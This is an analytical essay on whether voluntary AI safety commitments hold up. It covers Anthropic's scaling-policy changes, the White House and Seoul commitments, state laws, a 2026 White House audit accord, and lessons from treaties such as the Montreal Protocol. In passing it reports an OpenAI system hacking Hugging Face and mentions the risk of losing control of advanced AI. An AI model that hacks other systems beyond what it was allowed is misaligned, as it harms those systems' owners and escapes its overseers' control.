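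The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reported in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many close outside observers thought Anthropic had broken its commitments, and that some had concluded such promises were worthless. Anthropic's defence is stronger under the Seoul commitments than under its own 2023 policy, because it published the change and its reasons, as the Seoul commitments require. But a promise not to build something dangerous is meant for the time when others are tempted to build it, and competitors have little reason to rely on a promise that a company can withdraw as that time approaches.

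Anthropic has kept a conditional commitment to follow its industry recommendations in certain scenarios where it can be confident that other relevant developers are doing the same. In principle this is better than an unconditional promise because it rewards competitors for joining in, but it depends on verification, which no institution currently carries out for the companies. If Anthropic had to be sure of four rivals and was 90 per cent confident about each one independently, it would be only about 66 per cent confident that all four were complying.

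Not every change weakened the policy. Anthropic now publishes a report on the risks of its models every three to six months and aims to have outsiders review these reports. It also promised to keep its safeguards against biological and chemical weapons at least as strong as they were, though they cost money and sometimes block legitimate users. According to Anthropic's (2026) version history, an April 2026 update lets the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to keep the company to its public mission, request outside reviews and approve the reviewers. Another update clarifies that Anthropic remains free to pause whenever it thinks that is appropriate.

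Smaller changes followed a similar pattern for years. In 2024 Anthropic disclosed that it had finished one round of tests three days later than its three-month schedule allowed. It responded by extending the interval to six months, saying that rushing made the tests worse. In May 2025 it narrowed the security standard for its next level to no longer require protection against sophisticated insiders. Eight days later it announced that it had activated that level for a new model, Claude Opus 4. Each change may have been reasonable, but Anthropic was setting the standards it had to meet, and outsiders learned about the late tests only because it chose to tell them.

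Companies can also hold back a model without a binding promise. OpenAI halted the rollout of a new model over safety concerns in September 2026, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, said in a television interview that the company was pacing its progress, which "includes sometimes not training a model". This is evidence that companies can show restraint despite competition, but it doesn't show that the Seoul commitments caused the restraint. Several AI hacking incidents had also already alarmed the public when Altman spoke.

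### Kept, emptied and dropped

Companies kept some of the promises they made in Seoul. They kept others formally, but in a way that no longer restricts them much. They dropped the rest, either by withdrawing them or by never carrying them out.

| Promise | Outcome | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Publish a safety framework | Kept by twelve companies, dropped by eight | METR's counts in March and December 2025 |
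| Set thresholds for intolerable risk | Kept by nine, with differing and mostly qualitative definitions | Company frameworks |
| Explain changes in public | Kept by Anthropic | Its version history and stated reasons |
| Report on each model's capabilities and limits | Formally kept but emptied by Google in spring 2025 | Model card three weeks after release |
| Do not develop or deploy above the threshold | Formally kept but weakened at OpenAI and Google DeepMind | Exceptions that depend on competitors |
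| The same promise, without conditions | Dropped by Anthropic | 2026 policy |
| Develop shared thresholds (governments) | Dropped | None agreed by the Paris summit |

Companies have mostly kept the promises that required them to publish something. The promise to stop has fared worst, though it also has the least direct evidence, because no company has publicly said that it reached a threshold and could not reduce the risk.

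### A scorecard for the earlier White House promises

The Seoul commitments also restate, almost word for word, eight promises that companies made to the White House from July 2023 onward. These promises include testing models for dangerous abilities, protecting model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft, and labelling AI-generated images and sound. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) measured how well sixteen companies had kept the promises in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*

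The study split the eight promises into 30 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a company has a programme to detect insider threats. A company scored a point only if its own public documents showed that the answer was yes by the end of 2024. Two researchers separately scored each company on each question, 480 scores in all. They agreed on 75.6 per cent and settled the rest in discussion with their co-authors.

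The average score was 53 per cent. OpenAI scored highest with 83 per cent, followed by Anthropic with 80. Apple, which signed a year after the first group, scored lowest with 13. The ten companies that also joined the Seoul commitments averaged about 63 per cent.

Protection of model weights was the weakest area. Eleven of the sixteen companies scored zero, including Meta and Nvidia. The paper gives the average as 17 per cent in its abstract and 22.9 per cent in its results section, but the individual scores it reports fit the lower figure. Companies did best on labelling AI-generated content, with 92 per cent, partly because those that make no images or sound received the points automatically. Only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that they shared non-public information about risks with the government.

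A low score does not prove that a company broke its promise, because companies had mostly not promised to publish evidence, and describing security in detail may help thieves. But the scoring was also generous in places. Meta received the point for protecting children because it works with child-safety organisations, even though encryption on its platforms prevents it from detecting some abuse.

Wang and colleagues also found that the first seven signatories scored 69 per cent on average and the next eight about 45 per cent. They suspect that the early signatories' business practices already fitted the promises better. If so, part of the difference reflects what companies would have done anyway, and the promises changed their behaviour less than the scores suggest. The White House had set up no way to monitor whether companies kept the promises. The researchers recommend that future promises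 specify what evidence would count as success, suit each company's role, and require a public progress report, for example after six months.

### The Hiroshima reporting framework

The G7 has tried to supply that missing step. Its 2023 Hiroshima code of conduct lists eleven actions for developers of advanced AI. In February 2025 the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly rich countries, launched a questionnaire through which companies report how they apply the code. The questionnaire covers how companies identify and manage risks, secure their systems, handle incidents and label AI-generated content, as well as what they publish about their models and what research they fund.

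Twenty organisations took part in the first round, according to a September 2025 OECD report. They included Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, as well as Japanese companies such as Fujitsu, NEC and SoftBank. Participation is voluntary and open to organisations outside the G7.

The OECD publishes the answers but does not audit them or penalise companies for misleading ones. The common format still makes it easier to compare companies and notice when one changes its answer from year to year. However, readers cannot tell from the answers whether a company that reports regular security tests runs them. Wang and colleagues could have scored such answers, but their scores would still have measured disclosure more than conduct.

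### From promises to laws

Some of the Seoul promises are now law. GovAI describes company frameworks as a foundation for California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU's AI Act. Lawmakers could copy a practice leading companies already followed, which made it harder for those companies to call the rules unworkable. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed a more demanding bill in 2024 and a year later signed SB 53, which relies mainly on transparency. Congress remained deadlocked over national rules.

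California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires the largest developers to "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a safety framework that includes thresholds for catastrophic risk. A developer that breaks its own framework therefore breaks the law, whereas doing so carried no legal penalty under the Seoul commitments. The law also requires a report on each new frontier model no later than its release, which closes the gap that Google used in 2025. A company might still argue that an experimental version is not a release, because the law exempts access given mainly for testing.

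California does not set the thresholds, however, and a company may weaken its framework if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. Anthropic withdrew its promise to pause less than two months after the law took effect. The company addresses the law's requirements in a separate document.

The EU's code of practice, which developers can sign to show that they comply with the AI Act, is stricter on this point. Signatories must define measurable levels of risk, including at least one that their model has not yet reached. They may proceed with a model only if they judge its risks acceptable, which comes close to the Seoul promise not to deploy. The EU can fine companies that break the Act itself. Signing the code is optional, and Meta refused in 2025, but companies that don't sign must show their compliance in some other way.

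New York's law takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to *New York RAISE Act*, a November 2026 report by The Paypers, developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue will have to publish frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California. The maximum fine for a first violation is $1 million, which is small for companies of that size.

A similar Illinois law takes effect on the same day. It is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large developers, starting in 2028 (Morrison Foerster, *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, 2026). An audit could reveal a breach that the company would rather hide, which neither the Seoul commitments nor the OECD questionnaire can do reliably.

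These laws make the promises more durable for companies that do business in those places, but they do less for the international side of the Seoul agreement. A Chinese developer that sells nothing in California or Europe has no new duties under them, and American companies have no better way than before to check what that developer is doing.

### The White House accord and its auditors

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and leaders from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which now owns xAI, signed a voluntary accord. Its formal title is the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*). The accord followed a series of AI security incidents, including one in which an OpenAI system hacked the AI company Hugging Face. All six companies had already joined the Seoul commitments, counting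 xAI's signature as SpaceX's.

The accord is under 400 words long and has four main points, according to New Vision's *What's in Trump's AI deal and who has reacted?* (2026). Companies promise "robust internal controls" in areas such as cybersecurity and biological and chemical threats, and promise to keep their models from hacking other systems in unintended ways. An independent external auditor will assess whether the controls work. A committee of each company's board will then review the internal and external auditors' reports.

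The auditor is the accord's main addition to what the companies promised in Seoul. There they agreed to have outsiders test their models for dangers, but did not commit to audits of their internal controls. Public accounts of the accord, however, mention no thresholds and no promise to withhold a dangerous model. Trump called the accord "morally binding" and praised the companies' "self-policing". Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026) pointed out in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* that the companies were already taking some of these steps or had promised them before.

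Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, reports that each company agreed to form an internal safety team, hire an auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls by 31 December. Minimum internal standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027, and companies will "aim" to hold a board committee meeting on compliance by then. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

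That order means a company may hire its auditor a month before it has a standard for the auditor to apply. If the company then writes an easy standard, it can pass an honest audit without becoming safer. The companies also hire the auditors, so an auditor who wants to keep the contract has a reason to be lenient. Financial auditors face the same conflict, but they apply accounting rules that their clients did not write, and regulators can punish them.

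The audits could still produce better evidence than the companies' own reports. An auditor with access to internal records could check whether tests took place before a release, whether managers ignored warnings and whether the company has the security measures it describes in public. The New York Times reported on the day of the signing that OpenAI had disregarded staff concerns about security months before the Hugging Face incident, a kind of problem that outsiders cannot detect by reading a published framework. The audits' value depends largely on whether the results become public, or at least reach a government that can act on them.

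The accord leaves open the possibility that governments will later write its measures into law. The voluntary audits could then serve as a trial for the mandatory ones that begin in Illinois in 2028, but they would cover only American companies. Anthropic's conditional promise and the exceptions that OpenAI and Google DeepMind wrote for themselves depend on what all serious competitors do, including some in China.

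## Whether narrow agreements last and lead to broader ones

Governments have made agreements on trade, pollution and weapons for far longer than on AI. Most treaties researchers have studied statistically produced no measurable benefit. However, the Montreal Protocol on ozone-depleting chemicals began in 1987 as a modest deal among 24 countries and the European Economic Community, and every country has since joined.

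### What 224 studies of treaties found

In 2022 Steven Hoffman and colleagues published the first review to combine the statistical evidence on what treaties achieve. They searched about 24,000 records and found 224 relevant studies, of which only 82 gave enough detail to combine. More than 250,000 treaties exist. Co-author Mathieu Poirier told Nautilus that the team analysed 53 of them.

The studies measured outcomes as different as trade flows and child labour, so to compare them the team converted each result into a Z-statistic, the estimated effect divided by its standard error (a measure of uncertainty). If a treaty raised trade by 4 per cent and the standard error was 2 percentage points, the Z-statistic is 2. A large study can produce a high Z-statistic from a small effect, so the averages are a better guide to the strength of the evidence that treaties worked than to the size of their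 effects.

Poirier and Hoffman report in *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work* that only treaties on trade and finance consistently had their intended effects. They found no measurable benefit from treaties on the environment, human rights, humanitarian crises, maritime issues or security, and some may have done harm. Child labour rose in countries that joined the UN Convention on the Rights of the Child, perhaps because repressive governments gained diplomatic credit for signing and faced no penalty for ignoring the text. Two of the largest social benefits came from a trade agreement, the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), which was associated with less child labour and easier migration.

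The team also compared four design features in the fields outside trade and finance. Enforcement, such as financial sanctions or expulsion, was the only one linked to better results. Complaint procedures, oversight and transparency made no detectable difference. This is discouraging for AI, where most arrangements so far offer transparency at best. The finding suggests that transparency without penalties is unlikely to be enough, but inspections could still matter because a government cannot punish a breach it has not discovered.

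The review covers only treaties among more than two countries, so it leaves out the Soviet–American hotline and naval agreement, and it would leave out any agreement between only the United States and China. Security treaties are also hard to evaluate statistically, because nobody can count the wars that an agreement prevented. Governments choose which treaties include sanctions, so some of the apparent benefit of enforcement may come from the kinds of problems those treaties address or the countries that sign them.

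Treaties negotiated in larger forums had weaker effects, possibly because consensus among many countries waters down the terms. This gives some support to negotiating in small groups, but the subject matter may explain part of the difference. The forums with measurable effects were economic ones such as the World Trade Organization (WTO), which is itself very large. Studies also found bigger effects when they measured from a treaty's signing rather than from its ratification or entry into force. Poirier and Hoffman think the negotiations themselves may influence governments. If so, a political commitment could provide much of a treaty's benefit. Another explanation is that governments tend to sign when they have already decided to change course.

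### High compliance and easy promises

Governments keep most of their international agreements, even though they rarely punish each other for breaches. In the early 1990s several lawyers and political scientists concluded from this that enforcement matters little. *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News for Cooperation?* (Downs, Rocke and Barsoom, 1996) calls this group the managerial school and argues that it misread the evidence.

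They compare treaties to school concerts. A school board member notices that her district's orchestras make as few mistakes as a neighbouring district's, although her district has cut rehearsals by 75 per cent, and concludes that rehearsals are useless. But her orchestras may have switched to easier music. Similarly, governments may comply so often because they avoid promising anything difficult. To learn whether enforcement matters, a researcher must account for an agreement's depth.

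Their model shows why deeper promises need stronger penalties. Two countries each start with tariffs of 100 per cent and agree to cut them. If one cheats, the other suspends the agreement for a time. A cut of 5 per cent holds if the suspension would last two periods. Larger cuts make cheating more profitable, so they need longer suspensions. Even the harshest threat in the model, ending the agreement forever, supports a cut of only about 37 per cent when each country values the next period at 95 per cent of the present one.

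American arms control offers some support. The SALT II agreement of 1979 limited missile launchers but allowed each side's total number of nuclear weapons to grow by 50 to 70 per cent. Later treaties on missiles and conventional forces required real cuts with little formal enforcement, but Downs and colleagues hesitate to count these as deep, because the Soviet system that had built the weapons was collapsing. In trade, penalties did grow as agreements became deeper. Under GATT, a country that lost a dispute could veto retaliation against itself. When governments agreed on much more demanding rules and founded the WTO, they made retaliation automatic unless every member objected.

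The managerial school reasonably replies that many breaches are not deliberate (Chayes and Chayes, 1993, *On compliance*). A treaty may be unclear, a government may lack the money or staff to carry it out, or conditions may change after it signs. Punishment does little to fix these problems, and retaliation can hurt countries that have complied. Clearer rules, technical help and regular consultation would do more. Chayes and Chayes also recognise that a treaty can fail even when its members comply. Members of the international whaling convention kept fully to their quotas, yet the whale population crashed because the quotas were too high.

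Both sides cite oil tankers as evidence. From 1954 governments limited how much oil a ship could discharge at sea, but for more than two decades discharges ran at three to thirty times the legal limit. In 1978 governments began to require tankers to carry separate tanks for ballast water. Owners complied almost perfectly, even though the tanks cost money and took up cargo space. Inspectors could see whether a ship had the equipment, which supports the managerial emphasis on clear and transparent rules. Ports could also detain a ship that lacked the right certificate, costing its owner about $20,000 a day, which supports Downs and colleagues.

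AI negotiators could seek promises about what a model will do or about the equipment in large data centres. A promise about a model's behaviour resembles the old limit on tanker discharges, because a breach can happen unseen. A promise about equipment resembles the rule on tankers' tanks, but it would still need something like the power to detain a ship, such as a halt to chip deliveries.

### How the Montreal Protocol grew

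In 1974 two chemists, F. Sherwood Rowland and Mario Molina, proposed that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) were destroying the ozone layer, which shields life from ultraviolet light. CFCs were in refrigerators, air conditioners, aerosol cans and foam mattresses. In March 1985 governments signed a convention in Vienna that mainly provided for research. Two months later, British scientists reported the ozone hole over Antarctica. In October 1986 DuPont, which made about a quarter of the world's CFCs, said that substitutes could be on the market in volume within five years, given the right incentives.

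The Montreal Protocol signed in September 1987 was narrow, covering five CFCs and three halons (chemicals used in fire extinguishers). Developed countries had to halve their production and consumption of the CFCs from 1986 levels by 1998, but only had to freeze production and consumption of the halons, according to the OECD's *Experience with the Use of Trade Measures in the Montreal Protocol* (1997). Developing countries that used little of the chemicals had ten more years to comply.

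The protocol also put pressure on countries that stayed out. Members could not import the listed chemicals from them. Each member also had a limit on its consumption, defined as production plus imports minus exports, and from 1993 it could no longer subtract exports to non-members. For example, if a country with a limit of 80 tonnes made 100 tonnes and exported 30 to members, its consumption was 70 tonnes and it complied, but if it exported the 30 tonnes to non-members, its consumption was 100 tonnes and it broke the limit. Exporters therefore had a reason to persuade their customers to join. Members never had to enforce these sanctions against anyone, but the sanctions may still have been needed, because the threat of them could have been enough.

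In 1990 the members also created a Multilateral Fund to pay for poorer countries' switch to other chemicals. By 2012 it had supported more than 6,000 projects and activities worth over $2.5 billion, according to *Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (2012), a history by the UN Environment Programme. When a country missed its targets, a committee worked with it on a plan to catch up, much as the managerial school would recommend.

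The members then tightened the limits quickly. Expert panels reviewed the science and the available technology at least every four years. For chemicals already on the list, the members could agree on an "adjustment", which bound every member six months later without new ratification. Adding a chemical required an amendment, which bound only the countries that ratified it.

| Chemicals | Original limit for developed countries | Limit after the 1992 meeting |
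|---|---|---|
| Five main CFCs | 50% cut by 1998 | Phase-out by the end of 1995 |
| Three halons | Freeze from 1993 | Phase-out by the end of 1993 |
| Carbon tetrachloride | None in 1987 | Phase-out by the end of 1995 |

By 2011 the protocol had 197 parties, which had together cut their consumption of ozone-depleting substances by about 98 per cent.

Downs and colleagues doubt that the original protocol was deep. They cite economists who found that it mostly wrote down cuts that polluters were ready to make anyway, and note that most of the early reductions came before ratification. The United States, for example, had banned most CFC aerosols in 1978. This criticism fits the 1987 limits better than the later ones. Poorer countries would probably have kept using cheap CFCs for longer without the fund and the trade rules. The shallow start may have helped, since it brought governments into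 a system that could tighten its rules once substitutes arrived and evidence of ozone damage grew. But the falling cost of substitutes made each step easier, and nobody can tell how far the members would have gone if substitutes had stayed expensive.

### Which of these features does AI share?

| Feature of the ozone agreement | Does AI have it? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Few producers | Yes | A handful of companies make frontier models and the machines behind advanced chips |
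| A quantity that officials can count | Partly | They can count chips, but struggle to measure what a model can do |
| Affordable substitutes | No | No safer technology offers the same economic and military benefits |
| Shared evidence of harm | Partly | Incidents have occurred, but experts disagree about the risk of catastrophe |
| Pressure on outsiders | Partly | Washington restricts chip exports but does not tie access to safety promises |
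| Money for poorer members | No | Neither the testing network nor the Seoul commitments came with a fund |
| Quick tightening by joint decision | No | Governments could not agree on shared risk thresholds by their 2025 deadline |

Governments could create the last three features. A safety agreement could give its members access to chips or a shared supercomputer, and it could let them revise a compute limit by joint decision. They would have to act faster than the ozone negotiators did, however, because six months is quick for a treaty but may be too slow for compute thresholds.

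The lack of substitutes is harder to fix. As alternatives to CFCs became cheaper, a government gained less by cheating, so the members could promise more without stronger penalties. The gain from breaking a limit on AI is likely to grow as the technology becomes more valuable, so an agreement that holds at first could later fail. Safety research might reverse this if it produced trustworthy systems nearly as useful as the most powerful ones. Developers would then lose little by accepting a ban on all other systems.

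### Small agreements as steps or as substitutes

Supporters of starting small believe early agreements create the tools for later ones. Scher and Thiergart (2025), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, conclude that working verification could catalyze agreements, as it has before. If Chinese and American engineers jointly tested a way to check how a data centre uses its chips, their governments could later agree on a limit without first spending years on the inspection method.

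The order of Cold War agreements gives the building-block view some support. Within nine years of the 1963 hotline agreement, Washington and Moscow had reached further agreements on nuclear tests, outer space, the spread of nuclear weapons, the seabed, accidental war and incidents at sea, and had signed their first limits on long-range missiles. But the early agreements may have had little to do with the later ones, since fear of nuclear war and improving relations could have produced them all. The 1972 missile limits were also modest, because they froze land-based launchers at roughly their existing numbers and let both sides add missiles on submarines.

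The most ambitious version of the staged approach for AI comes from researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American non-profit that warns of human extinction from advanced AI. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, November 2025) proposes that a coalition led by the United States and China halt, possibly for decades, progress towards AI that is much smarter than people at every mental task. An appendix sets out stages that start with confidence-building and transparency and end with the full agreement.

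In that final stage, the coalition would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations and monitor those above 10²². Anyone with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100 chips would have to keep the chips in a monitored facility. If each chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second, 16 of them would need about 18 days to reach the monitoring threshold and about five years to reach the ban. An unmonitored group could therefore do small experiments but could not quickly train a banned model. The coalition would also restrict research into better algorithms, which would be much harder to check than chips.

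Scher and colleagues do not think the early stages would be enough. They estimate that an American pause might gain about six months before a Chinese company caught up. A pause by both countries, without enforcement elsewhere, would probably last a couple of years before the next competitor arrived. They also acknowledge that governments lack the political will for their agreement, which no state has adopted. Aaron Scher is an author of both papers, so they are not independent evidence that verification leads to agreement.

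Critics of small agreements fear that each bloc will build its own rules and then defend them. Villalobos and Maas warned of rival treaties led by Washington and Beijing, and something similar has begun with Pax Silica and China's World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization. Small groups also leave most countries without a say over risks they share. The Montreal Protocol avoided much of this because any state could join, and poorer states received extra time and, later, money. Pax Silica has also added members, but it imposes no obligations on them, and the Montreal Protocol relied on obligations to protect the ozone layer.

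A narrow agreement can also reduce the pressure for a broader one. The 1963 treaty on nuclear tests banned explosions in the atmosphere, in space and under water but allowed them underground. It ended most of the radioactive fallout that had alarmed the public, but testing continued. Governments did not complete a treaty against all nuclear tests until 1996, and it has never entered into force. An AI incident channel could have a similar effect if leaders pointed to it in response to calls for limits on AI. Still, critics of a narrow agreement have to show that a broader one was within reach. In 1963 the two superpowers could not agree on inspections for underground tests, so the realistic alternative may have been no treaty.

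Starting with a few members may also allow deeper commitments. Downs and colleagues suggest limiting membership to states that will rarely need to break the rules, so that members can set high standards and enforce them. They say they do not know whether governments must choose between solving a problem thoroughly and including everyone. Even a deep agreement among three countries can leave most of the problem unaddressed.

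### Does timing decide?

In *The Early Death of International AI Governance*, Anton Leicht argues that both sides of this dispute give too much weight to design. His main example is the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, in which the United States, Britain, Japan, France and Italy limited the size and guns of their warships. The naval arms race had continued for more than three years after the First World War, despite its obvious cost. It stopped only when Britain could no longer afford it and the United States had little need for more ships.

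Leicht expects governments to treat AI the same way, making narrow deals in reaction to particular shocks, such as a major cyberattack or the spread of a dangerous system to a hostile group. He thinks detailed plans made in advance will go out of date because governments keep changing their minds about what AI is for. Officials who begin by negotiating over deepfakes may find two years later that their leaders care about military power and no longer trust the earlier compromises. He recommends preparing short, separable proposals that leaders could adopt in a late-night crisis meeting.

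His reading of 1922 convincingly explains when the powers agreed, but is less convincing about what they chose to limit. Coe and Vaynman note that the same governments failed to limit armies and air forces, which were harder to check than battleships. The favourable moment therefore produced an agreement only where the parties could check compliance, which is a reason to develop verification before such a moment comes.

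The naval treaty also had trouble with compliance. Historians cited by Downs and colleagues found that Japan broke the treaty's rules systematically and often in secret, and that the United States failed to detect most of the violations. When American officials knew of or suspected a violation, domestic politics discouraged them from responding. Two American aircraft carriers also weighed close to 36,000 tons, above the 33,000-ton limit for converted ships. The treaty slowed the building of battleships for more than a decade, but it shows that limits on even easily counted weapons need governments willing to respond to violations.

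Chatham House, a British think tank, reaches a conclusion close to Leicht's. It argues that a substantive and durable system for AI may emerge only after a crisis, once doing nothing would hurt governments more politically than cooperating would. Until then, it sees several obstacles. The United States can regulate its own companies without a treaty, and China will not let outsiders examine its models. International bodies cannot enforce rules, companies know far more than regulators, and governments disagree about basic facts. The Chatham House analysis refers to Leicht's work, so the two sources are not fully independent.

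Both wrote before Washington and Beijing agreed in September 2026 to set up an incident channel. The agreement followed several AI hacking incidents but no catastrophe, and it is narrow, as Leicht predicted. It counts against Chatham House's judgment that current conditions make cooperation "near impossible". But it provides little evidence on the larger claim, because the channel has not opened and so is neither substantive nor durable.

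The strongest reason not to wait for a crisis is that some harms cannot be undone. Governments could still repair the ozone layer after they discovered the hole, but if people permanently lost control of an advanced AI system, it would be too late to negotiate. Scher and colleagues add that a limit may become harder to verify over time, as chips spread and supply chains become less concentrated. A severe but survivable accident might bring governments together, but the first serious accident may not be of that kind. Haste is also dangerous, and Leicht himself cites the damage done by the Treaty of Versailles.

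Binding limits on ozone-depleting chemicals followed both preparation and a shock. Governments had discussed controls since 1981 and already had a convention when the ozone hole was reported in the news. They agreed on binding limits little more than two years later.

### Rules for leaving

An agreement can also end because a member lawfully withdraws. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, compares the exit terms of earlier treaties on weapons and the environment. These terms mainly set out what a dissatisfied member must do to leave, and none defines what would show that the treaty had achieved its purpose and could end.

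| Treaty | Notice a member must give | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Washington Naval Treaty, 1922 | Two years | Japan gave notice in 1934, and the limits ended for everyone in 1936 |
| Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, 1972 | Six months | The United States left in 2002 |
| Biological Weapons Convention, 1972 | Three months | Nobody has left, but Russia's president later admitted a violation |
| Montreal Protocol, 1987 | One year, after an initial four years | Nobody has left |
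| Paris Agreement, 2015 | One year, after an initial three years | The United States left, rejoined and gave notice again |

The length of a treaty's notice period has not reliably determined whether members stay. The Soviet biological weapons programme also shows that a state may prefer to stay in a treaty and cheat. Exit terms still matter because they affect who joins. A government unsure how dangerous or useful AI will become is more likely to accept a limit if it can leave later, although that freedom makes the limit less valuable to everyone else.

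Finke proposes a five-year agreement in which China and the members of NATO would limit training compute. During that time, a new organisation would work out the conditions under which governments could safely raise the limit. The conditions would cover loss of control, misuse and severe social disruption. If the signatories could not agree on them, they could extend the limit for two years or let it end. In the ozone agreements, governments began with research and added limits later. Finke thinks AI moves too fast for that, so the limits should come first.

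If an agreement has a fixed end date, developers who expect it to lapse can use its final year to prepare chips, data and staff for a race. In game-theory terms, the threat of losing future cooperation weakens as the final round approaches. Regular renewal helps only if members believe renewal is likely.

Finke would also let a member leave with four months' notice after an extraordinary event, such as a country outside the agreement catching up. He bases the notice period on the fastest construction of a frontier data centre to date, which took about four months. That protects the remaining members only if they can build equally fast. If a new site took 12 months, a state planning to leave could secretly begin construction eight months before giving notice and have its site ready on the day it left. The others, starting when they received the notice, would finish eight months after its departure.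 A 12-month notice period would remove that gap but would keep a member bound for longer in a real emergency. Monitoring construction by satellite could reduce the problem without lengthening the notice period. Finke would leave out the withdrawal clause if no outside country could realistically catch up.

Political commitments usually have no such procedure. Leicht's model for a narrow, reactive deal is the 2015 agreement on Iran's nuclear programme, which he considers far more effective than many broader efforts against the spread of nuclear weapons. Iran mostly complied, but the United States abandoned the deal in 2018 without having to give notice. Either president could drop the AI incident channel just as easily. A promise to give several months' notice would not stop them, but a side whose message went unanswered would not have to wonder whether the channel still existed.
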